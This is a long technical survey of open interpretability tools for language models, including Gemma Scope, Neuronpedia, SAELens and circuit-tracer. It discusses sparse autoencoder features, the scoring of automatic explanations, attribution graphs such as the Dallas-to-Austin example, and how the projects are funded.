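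The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile. Smith and colleagues wanted less work on improving SAEs for their own sake, but still considered them useful for exploring strange behavior in a model. For instance, SAEs had helped them spot accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in their own dataset. McDougall and colleagues likewise say they are less excited about new SAE designs than about large-scale circuit analysis and practical debugging. They present Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge in such research, and say the quality of the work that used the first release encouraged them. In its announcement, the team mentions the change of priorities and says it hopes the tools will be useful to the community.

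Cost was probably another reason for the release, although the team doesn't say so. DeepMind already had the training code and computing power, and most outside groups had neither. If SAEs are only moderately useful, few groups could justify training a whole suite, but they may still benefit a lot from a free one. This is a decent argument for the release, but it doesn't show that the computing power was better spent on SAEs than on something else. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

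### What outside groups have found

Some of the most informative studies have tested whether features represent what they appear to represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues examined features that appear to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step reasoning with those on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, some using Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, and selected the 100 features whose activations differed most in each.

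They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Many supposed reasoning features may therefore respond mainly to words such as "wait" or "let". For the rest, they had a language model write counterexamples, both unrelated text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No feature passed all the tests.

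Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose reasoning text always produces a cue of strength 1 in one direction, plus a varied component of about the same total size spread over 100 other directions, or roughly 0.1 in each. They analyze an older sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the features. If the penalty weight is 0.4, the best solution reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets any below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while about 95% of the other components become zero. Their theorem implies that on average no more than 5.4% of the varied component's squared size remains. The model is deliberately simple and JumpReLU uses a different penalty, though they prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. Still, the model shows how an SAE could preserve a word that accompanies reasoning and lose most of the reasoning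 itself.

The second release makes it easy to repeat a study on models of different sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether language models' descriptions of features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. It analyzes every layer of Gemma 3 27B and repeats the core analyses on the 1B and 12B models. The main pattern held at all three sizes, and a similar one appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Without public SAEs, the researchers would first have had to train one for every layer of four models.

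Other researchers use ready-made SAEs from the suites. *A Few Bad Neurons* (January 2026) attaches Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs to Gemma 2 2B and 9B to look for features that predict sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false belief. The paper came out well after Gemma 3, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers the older SAEs. Gemma 2 may be becoming a familiar model that people keep returning to, like GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind more or less planned this, saying in 2024 that it wanted to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research.

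### Suites for Llama and Qwen

Other groups have published similar collections. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) describes 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes for each of four positions in 32 layers. The team, mostly at Fudan University, wanted to spare people redundant training and give them a "common language". *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released an SAE for a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

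| Suite | Models | Places in each layer | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | same three, plus transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | same three, plus transcoders and multi-layer tools | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |

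The Qwen team is more interested than DeepMind in using SAEs to develop models. In one example, a Qwen3 model switches to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team finds a strongly active feature for Chinese text and suppresses it, and the answer stays in English.

Outsiders have also begun to use this suite. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looks at what happens inside Qwen3 1.7B when it declines to answer a question and when it makes up an answer. The study found a group of features linked to refusal, including one that promotes "As", the word that opens the model's refusals. It found no feature that marks a made-up answer. The SAE alone can't show whether the model has no internal signal for making things up or has one that this SAE failed to learn.

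### A dataset without an answer key

In some ways, these suites work like a shared dataset. The files are public and don't change, so "feature 6510" of a particular Gemma Scope SAE is the same direction for everyone, and a second group can check a claim about it directly. The suites also give researchers a fixed baseline. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which proposes a new method, includes named Gemma Scope SAEs among its baselines. Such comparisons need care because some of the study's other baselines were trained on about 50 million tokens, while every Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 4 billion.

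Unlike a labeled dataset, an SAE doesn't come with correct answers. It is the output of a training run, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a single true set of concepts to check it against. If two researchers find the same feature in the same SAE, they have confirmed each other's reading of that SAE, but the feature may still be an accident of training. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few SAEs that differ only in their random initialization, so researchers can check whether a feature appears in more than one of them.

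SAEs can also leave out information that affects the model's predictions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the reconstruction errors of Gemma Scope SAEs into a part that is a linear function of the original activation and a part that isn't. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both parts worsened the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size. Everyone who relies on the same SAE misses the same information. Outsiders can't investigate this by retraining Gemma Scope exactly, because its training text is private, whereas Llama Scope used a public dataset, SlimPajama.

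Researchers can still test an SAE on narrow questions whose answers they already know. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption because they knew which words start with S, and anyone can run the same test on another public SAE and compare the scores.

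## Neuronpedia and SAELens: a public database of features

A published SAE is a file of numbers, and somebody still has to work out what each feature means. The first Gemma Scope release has 30 million features, and looking through them at one minute each would take a person 57 years without a break. Neuronpedia, a public website, does the routine part of this work in advance. It has a page for each feature, with the texts that activate the feature most and usually a short explanation from a language model. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, also runs SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading published ones.

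### A game about neurons

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He started with OpenAI's data and code for explaining neurons automatically and Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of texts that activate each neuron. The automatic explanations weren't very good, so Lin turned the site into a game in which people tried to write better ones and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

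Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. Joseph Bloom had just trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and Lin published pages for all of their roughly 295,000 features. From then on, the two built the site for researchers. Neuronpedia's relaunch announcement compares it to the shared databases of genes and proteins in biology. It also says that nobody knew which functions researchers would need, so the plan was to build quickly and drop whatever turned out to be useless.

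The site has offered an API, which lets programs request its data and run its tools, since March 2024. Lin released the code on 31 March 2025, after pausing work on most new functions for two months to clean it up.

### Following feature 23973

One of Bloom's features has the ID `gpt2-small@2-res-jb:23973`. The ID combines the model, the SAE (layer 2, residual stream, Joseph Bloom) and the feature's number among the SAE's 24,576. The feature's Neuronpedia page lists the hook point as `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream as it enters the third layer.

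To make such a page, the software runs the model on a large sample of text and records where the feature is active. Here the sample was 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens. The feature was active on roughly 250 of those tokens, or 0.008%. Feature pages normally show the excerpts with the strongest activations and highlight the tokens responsible.

The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $u_i$ is token $i$'s column in the unembedding, the feature's direct effect on that token's logit is proportional to $d \cdot u_i$. The tokens with the highest values are "ansson" (1.16), "ansen" (1.15) and " Joh" (1.07), followed by endings such as "anna" and "anson". This calculation leaves out what the remaining ten layers do with the feature, so for such an early layer it is only a hint of the feature's full effect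 on the output.

There are two automatic explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote: the name "Johansen". GPT-4o mini wrote: repeated mentions of the name "John".

Both explanations are probably wrong. GPT-2 has a single token for "John" but splits rarer names into pieces, so "Johansson" becomes " Joh" and "ansson", and "Johanna" becomes " Joh" and "anna". The feature promotes just these endings, which suggests that it responds to the fragment " Joh" and helps the model finish the name. "Johansen" is only one such name. "Repeated mentions of John" describes something quite different, and someone studying the IOI task, where part of the circuit detects a repeated "John", could easily find this feature by searching the explanations and mistake it for part of the circuit.

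A live test could settle the question. The user types in a sentence, such as "Scarlett Johansson met John", and the server runs the model and shows the feature's activation on each token. If " Joh" activates the feature and "John" doesn't, GPT-4o mini's explanation is wrong. Neuronpedia introduced live testing because the strongest examples can be misleading, and its developers called it crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature. It isn't available for every model, and in late 2025 Neuronpedia had a button for requesting it for *Gemma-3-1B*.

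Top examples and live tests show only when a feature is active. To see what it does to the output, the user can steer the model with it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, d$$

The user sets the strength $\alpha$, along with the randomness of the model's writing and its random seed. If a high $\alpha$ made GPT-2 small produce a lot of Johanssons, that would be evidence that the feature really promotes such names. (A very high $\alpha$ can also make a model write nonsense, which says little about the feature.)

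### What a paper can cite

Every feature has its own web address, made up of the three parts of its ID. Users can post the link, embed the page in an article, comment on the feature or collect several features in a list. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that adding a few characters to the address returns the same data in JSON, so a program can read it.

A reader who doubts a paper's claim about a feature can look at the feature's examples on Neuronpedia and try a few sentences within a minute, without installing anything. Previously, they would have had to find the SAE, load it in the right format and collect activations themselves.

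However, although a feature's address is permanent, the explanations on its page can change, since anyone can request a new one from another model, vote on the existing ones or write their own. A paper should therefore quote the explanation it relied on and name the method and model that produced it. It should also give the location of the SAE's weights, which the page usually lists, because the short names omit details. For example, Neuronpedia's *16-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* refers to one of several SAEs of that size that Google DeepMind trained for the layer, and only the configuration shows that it is the one with an average of 78 active features.

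When a user steers a model or runs a search on their own text, Neuronpedia stores the output, and anyone who opens the shared link sees the stored copy. This saves about ten seconds and some GPU time, but the copy shows only one run, so a reader who wants to check the result has to run it again.

### How a language model writes the explanation

The original method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read excerpts with the neuron's activation written next to each token, then summarized what the active tokens had in common. Neuronpedia uses the same approach for SAE features and lists the method and model under each explanation.

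Other methods give the language model different evidence. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes the site's imitation of a method Anthropic used. This method gives the language model the token with the strongest activation in each excerpt, the 24 tokens around it, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Those output tokens would probably have helped with feature 23973.

The label also depends on which language model writes it. One Gemma 2 2B feature was active on the phrase "study population was non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech". Only the first label implies that the feature would activate on "condensed milk" in a cookbook. In another case, Gemini and Claude both labeled a Llama feature "consciousness", but they had seen the same examples, so their agreement is weak evidence. The label that OpenAI's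 o3 gave one GPT-2 feature begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms", which looks like part of the model's working notes and suggests that most of these labels go online without anyone reading them first.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, explaining the 64 million features of Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $55,000 with Llama and $8.5 million with the earlier methods. EleutherAI also found that the models' explanations were similar to those written by people. If so, the game would have lost most of its purpose even if Lin had kept it running.

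### Scoring an explanation

Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation. They gave a language model the explanation and a text, without the real activations, and had it predict the activation on each token. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real values, so predictions that are all double the real values are not penalized. Neuronpedia displays scores of this kind on a scale up to 100.

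Suppose that feature 23973 really does respond to " Joh", and split the test sentence into five tokens: "Scarlett", "Joh", "ansson", "met", "John". The real activations might be 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. Three explanations would then do very differently:

| Explanation | Simulated activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| names that begin with the token "Joh" | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| personal names | 10, 10, 10, 0, 10 | 0.25 |
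| the name "John" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | −0.25 |

Real scoring uses many excerpts, but the principle is the same.

A cheaper method, from EleutherAI, asks only for yes or no. The language model sees an excerpt with some tokens highlighted and decides whether they should activate the feature, given the explanation. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* defines the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

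Here $P$ is the number of excerpts in which the highlighted tokens activated the feature, and $TP$ is how many of them the model got right. $N$ and $TN$ are the corresponding counts for excerpts with randomly highlighted tokens that didn't activate it. A model that always answers yes scores 0.5.

The test uses 100 excerpts of each kind. The active ones come in equal numbers from ten levels of activation strength, which is a good precaution because an explanation based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. This method penalizes explanations that are too narrow. For example, if 30 of the 100 active excerpts contained "Johansen" and the rest contained other "Joh" names, the explanation "Johansen" would score (0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65.

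This method is much more lenient with explanations that are too broad. The explanation "personal names" would be right for all 100 active excerpts. On the inactive excerpts, it would be wrong only when a randomly highlighted token belonged to a name. If that happened twice in 100, the score would be (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99. But if 2% of all tokens belonged to names, the sample behind the feature's page would contain about 63,000 name tokens, and the feature was active on only about 250 tokens. Someone who used the feature to detect names would miss nearly all of them. The same explanation gets 0.25 in the simulation example and 0.99 here, so readers can't interpret a score without knowing which method produced it.

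A low score can have several causes. The explanation may be bad even though the feature is clear, as with "Johansen". The judging model may be too weak to apply a good explanation. Or the feature may have several unrelated meanings, which one short phrase can't cover. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this last problem for neurons. It sorts a neuron's activating texts into groups, explains each group separately, then tests the explanations against the neuron's activations and revises them. It found meanings that single-pass methods had missed. A low score is therefore a reason to try another explanation before concluding that a feature is uninterpretable.

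A high score doesn't prove much about the model's computation either. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron could be causing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The explanation "periods" would score well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations only describe a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues activated with a few inserted words seem to be an example of this.

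Many features have no score. Neuronpedia's page for a GPT-2 feature that responds to "let us know" has a plausible explanation, the note "No Scores", and a button to generate another explanation. A visitor can't tell from the explanation alone whether anyone has tested it.

### SAELens: one way to load them all

Neuronpedia is useful for looking at features one at a time, but an experiment that needs thousands of them has to load the SAE itself. With SAELens, this takes two lines:

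```python
from sae_lens import SAE
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gpt2-small-res-jb", "blocks.2.hook_resid_pre")
```

The first name refers to Bloom's set of residual stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, and the second identifies the one that contains feature 23973. Once the SAE has loaded, `sae.encode(x)` turns an activation into feature strengths and `sae.decode(f)` turns them back into an activation. These calls work the same way for an SAE from Google DeepMind, Fudan University or a student.

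Loading SAEs from different groups is hard because every group saves them differently. The files may use different names for the same matrix, or the SAEs may use different activation functions. SAELens keeps a registry of known releases, with the location and format of each, and converts the SAEs when it loads them. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens explains that SAELens can also load any Hugging Face repository tagged "saelens", so people can publish an SAE without waiting for anyone to add it to the registry.

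Joseph Bloom and David Chanin have both maintained SAELens. Chanin, who led the study that discovered feature absorption, now does most of the development. The library can train several kinds of SAE, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. It can also train small SAEs on synthetic data whose true features the researcher chose, so the researcher can check whether the SAE finds them.

SAELens has made TransformerLens's hook names a common way to record where in a model an SAE belongs. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs and Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope entries use names such as `blocks.16.hook_resid_post`. But a hook name alone doesn't show whether TransformerLens had folded and centered the model's weights.

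The format has also changed. Before version 6, `from_pretrained` returned the SAE, its original configuration and a record of how often each feature was active. The current documentation shows it returning just the SAE. Hugging Face still displays the older code next to SAEs such as those in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* (dams2005, 2026), made for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. People who copy that code may have to edit it.

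### How a new release gets in

A group that has trained an SAE can make it public in both systems:

1. The group saves the SAE in SAELens format and uploads it to Hugging Face with the tag. Anyone can load it from that moment.
2. For Neuronpedia, the group fills in a form that takes less than five minutes. Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* promises a reply within 72 hours and describes the process as somewhat manual.
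3. SAEDashboard, a tool that works with any SAE in SAELens, runs the model on a sample of text and collects each feature's examples and statistics. It grew out of a program by Callum McDougall that reproduced Anthropic's feature pages, which is why the pages look so much alike everywhere.
4. Language models write the explanations, and Neuronpedia's team puts everything online.

The third step can take a lot of computing. Decode Research had finished about 20% of the pages and explanations for the first Gemma Scope when it applied for a separate grant to generate the rest. The weights of Gemma Scope 2 were public by December 2025, but Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, reported in late January that the team was still uploading pages for some models and expected to finish by 14 February. Researchers who could use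 the weights directly had several weeks' head start over those who depended on the website.

Groups can also avoid the queue by running their own copy of Neuronpedia, publicly or privately, with their own models and data. Lin wants them to contribute useful additions back, because his team had become a bottleneck for every collaboration.

### Size and use

In March 2025, Neuronpedia had over 4 terabytes of public data, including more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations from 11 models. In October 2026, its home page listed 40 models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than 5 terabytes of data. The page also offered a search over 50 million features, fewer than Gemma Scope 2 alone contains, so either the search omits many features or the number is out of date.

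The site has also returned to neurons. In a post of 9 November 2026, listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the team announced data on 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community, compared with the 10,000 explanations that players wrote by hand.

All the tools are free and, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, require "no setup and no GPU". A student with a cheap laptop can search for features by meaning, find the ones most active on a sentence, steer a model, and make attribution graphs. The models run on Neuronpedia's own GPUs, now through interp-engine, and the student is limited to the models and methods the site supports. For large jobs, the team would rather hand over the data than have someone request 100,000 features in a loop. It has reason to be careful, because a burst of simultaneous searches from anonymous visitors crashed the server in 2024,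 according to a comment on *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*.

Neuronpedia doesn't display its anonymous visitor statistics on its home page, so the best evidence of use is who publishes there. Its October 2026 list includes releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University, Goodfire and many individuals. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review of work on circuits by 18 researchers, including Lindsey and Ameisen, appeared on Neuronpedia, and Goodfire's own website just sends readers there. Laboratories that could easily host their own demonstrations evidently find the shared site worthwhile.

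The code repositories provide some weaker evidence. SAELens had about 1,000 stars and 196 forks (copies that people made to modify) in late 2025, and Neuronpedia had 794 stars and 98 forks in 2026. Most visitors to a website never look at its code, so Neuronpedia's figures are a poor measure of its audience. Neuronpedia provides a standard citation for papers, but a citation count would include both papers that depend on its data and papers that mention it in passing.

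### Who pays, and what would survive

Neuronpedia's first outside funding was $2,500 from a Manifund donor in July 2023. By 9 February 2024 all its grants had run out, and Lin was paying the bills himself. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year. About $90,000 of this was for taxes, and servers would cost $3,000 to $5,000 a month. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, repairs and fundraising.

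The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI, then funded Neuronpedia for a year. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* lists later support from OpenAI's Superalignment grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF, another AI safety fund. By late 2026 the site also listed Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as supporters. The nonprofit Ashgro handles the money.

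Neuronpedia is in a much safer position than in 2024, but it still has no income of its own. Its terms of use, last updated in January 2025, mention no plans to earn any and name Lin as the primary contributor. Bloom has moved to the UK AI Security Institute. SAELens gained at least four new outside contributors in the summer of 2026, which helps, though Chanin still had to keep up with their work.

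Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and also publishes its methods there, which creates a possible conflict of interest. This hardly matters while the site displays everyone's work side by side, but it would matter more if researchers came to rely on the site to decide which method is best.

If Neuronpedia closed, most of the material behind it would still be available. Decode publishes the code and data under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse them, even commercially. The public datasets include activations, explanations and descriptions of the SAEs, which another group could load into its own copy of the site. The SAEs are on Hugging Face, so SAELens could still load them.

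If Neuronpedia shut down, links in published papers would stop working unless someone took over the web address. Stored steering results might disappear, because they are private unless a user shares the link. Running the tools elsewhere would take GPUs and someone to maintain them, and the standard instructions for a local copy support only one model server at a time. When Lin released the code, he said the biggest risk was that it wasn't documented or organized well enough for other people to use. Readers could still check a paper that gives a feature's full ID, the location of the SAE's weights and the exact explanation.

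## Circuit-tracer: a company's method rebuilt for open models

A Neuronpedia page covers one feature, but a model's answer usually depends on many features, with those in early layers activating those in later ones. An attribution graph shows these influences for a single prompt. Anthropic developed the method on its own models, and an open library called circuit-tracer now lets other researchers use it on models such as Gemma and Qwen.

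### Making the effects add up

Influence is hard to trace through an ordinary transformer because the effects of its parts don't simply add. A change to one activation can make an attention head look at a different token, and an MLP neuron may respond to two inputs together but to neither alone. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by building a simplified copy of the model for one prompt at a time:

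1. A transcoder replaces each layer's MLP. Each of its active features adds its own direction to the residual stream.
2. The transcoder's output never quite matches the real MLP's, so the researchers add back the difference as an error term. The copy then gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, along with the numbers that normalization divides by. Attention still carries information between tokens, but in fixed proportions.
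4. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The researchers compute these contributions, which become the arrows of the graph.
5. They prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output.
6. They change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

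If an earlier feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to a later feature $t$, and the total input to $t$, are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ covers every route from $s$ to $t$ that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads.

In a made-up example, a "say Austin" feature gets 3.0 from a Texas feature (activation 5, weight 0.6), 1.0 from a "capital" feature (activation 2, weight 0.5) and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input of 3.5 is above its threshold of 1, so it is active. Without the Texas feature, its input would be 0.5 and it would be inactive.

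Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The largest aren't always the most important, since a feature can affect the output by way of other features. To rank the features, the researchers ignore the signs and convert the arrows into each target to shares that sum to 1. If one feature supplies half the input of a second, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With all the shares in a matrix $P$, the total over paths of every length is

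$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

The sum over paths is finite because influence only runs forward through the model, so every path ends. Pruning with the default settings removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and people then group similar features by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Gemma 2 2B can complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned that Dallas and Austin go together. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, made an attribution graph to find out which.

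They found features for Texas at the token "Dallas", partway between the prompt and the answer. One version of the graph on Neuronpedia groups six such features, in layers 4 to 20. It also has a group for capital cities, which includes a feature that shows how much a graph depends on its labels. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that an older automatic method explained this feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. But the output tokens the feature promotes most are all cities.

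Hanna and colleagues then tested the Texas features. They made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original strength (presumably their strength on the Oakland prompt), in layers 16 to 21 only. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%, and "Sacramento" wasn't among its top five answers. Afterward "Sacramento" had 30.3% and "Austin" 8.7%. (These figures are for a slightly different wording, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

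Neuronpedia's graph page lets people run similar tests without writing code. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the Texas group, and the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When he suppressed the "capital" group instead, it answered "Texas". Both results fit the two-step account, because each time the model lost one step and kept the other.

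The tests are less informative about how much the Texas features normally contribute. Multiplying an activation by −4 pushes it well outside its usual range, and a strong enough push can change an answer that the feature would ordinarily affect only a little. The graph also has paths that run directly from Dallas to Austin, so Gemma seems to use both the two-step route through Texas and a direct association between the cities.

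### Error terms and missing attention

An error term has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. It shows that the transcoder missed something, but not what the missing part was or which earlier features produced it, so anyone tracing the answer backward has to stop there.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The rest comes from error terms. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer, and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. Error terms were even more of a problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

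Holding attention fixed leaves a different gap. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally", and when "Aunt" appears again, an induction head leads the model to predict "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the head attended there, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues report that this made their graphs essentially useless in many cases, and they chose case studies where attention mattered less.

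Even a graph with small errors may describe the substitute model better than the original. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence their graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are good enough to suggest hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need testing. Predictions also got much worse many layers after a change.

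### From Claude to open models

Anthropic published the method on 27 March 2025, along with a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It shared the code for displaying graphs and detailed advice on the rest, but when Hanna and Piotrowski began their library, nobody had publicly released code for computing the graphs. Both were Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on 29 May. Outsiders could run the library two months after the paper, whereas they had only been able to read about Garcon, Anthropic's earlier internal system.

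The library was quick to build partly because it reused other shared tools. Its first Gemma transcoders came from Gemma Scope, its access to the model from TransformerLens, and its feature pages from Neuronpedia. It also inherits their problems. For example, its default version builds on `HookedTransformer`, which the TransformerLens maintainers plan to remove in the next major version, so someone will have to rewrite that part or keep using an old release of TransformerLens.

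With circuit-tracer, a researcher loads a model and its transcoders by name and makes a graph with one more line of code. Earlier open software for finding this kind of circuit needed a dataset and a metric, and had handled models of up to 2 billion parameters. Circuit-tracer needs only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues ran it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A free Google Colab GPU is enough for Gemma 2 2B, and people who don't want to install anything can make a graph on Neuronpedia in a few seconds.

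Neuronpedia's users made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks and had passed 7,000 by early August. The slowdown suggests that many of the early graphs came from people trying the tool once. The file format may be a more lasting contribution. Neuronpedia published a specification and a checker for graph files, so a group with its own software or transcoders can upload graphs that everyone else can open. Goodfire and EleutherAI both uploaded graphs this way.

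### The joint review of August 2025

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research jointly reviewed what they had learned from the method. EleutherAI had written a separate open library, and Goodfire had its own internal version. These two implementations are more independent checks on the method than circuit-tracer, because that project's mentors had led the original research.

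Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications mostly worked, producing graphs that generally made sense but had some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark where a clause ends. The model uses them on ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and changing them changed how it continued the sentence. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in something close to 11, while others promoted them regardless of the year. One feature responded to odd years by promoting even ones, which doesn't help with this task. The results were often less exciting than those on Claude, probably because the models were much smaller.

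Four of the teams also split the work of comparing eleven types of transcoder. For the main comparison, they trained each type for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and computed replacement scores on the same 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary ones, even those with as many parameters, but not dramatically. The size of the gap matters because cross-layer transcoders take far more memory to train.

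Improving other measures didn't always improve the replacement score. Adding a skip connection, as in some of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders, reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score on GPT-2, though it helped somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. In another test, the teams trained transcoders further so that the whole substitute model's predictions would match GPT-2's. The gap between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

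This comparison was a small common task, with a shared model, prompts and score, but the participants designed and scored it themselves. A high replacement score also shows only that little of the influence comes from error terms, not that the features work the way the model does. For example, other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, while attribution graphs of addition show a set of lookup tables, with features for cases such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure into separate features.

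They were also concerned that each graph covers only one prompt. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but people have to compare many graphs to work out how it adds in general. In many cases, too many error terms also made it impossible to trace the important circuits. They suggested, among other things, a benchmark of models with secret knowledge that researchers would try to uncover. This would supply known right answers, which attribution graphs otherwise lack.

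### Gemma 3, NNsight and attention

By November 2025, circuit-tracer had a second way to run models, through NNsight. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced a release that could use NNsight to trace circuits in any model in Hugging Face's transformers library, given a short mapping of the model's parts. The release also added dozens of new tests and let Neuronpedia trace circuits in Gemma 3.

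The library works with "any model" only if transcoders have been trained for that model, and training them is the expensive part. The *circuit-tracer* page on the Python Package Index lists transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, five Qwen3 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 requires the NNsight version, which the page describes as experimental, slower, and less memory-efficient.

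OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, has worked on the attention computation missing from circuit-tracer's graphs. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Neuronpedia could generate the group's graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. In these graphs, a sparse component replaces each attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. The graphs also show why attention moved from one token to another.

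The second part is possible because a head decides how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$ by multiplying two vectors, a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$. If each is a sum of contributions from features, then

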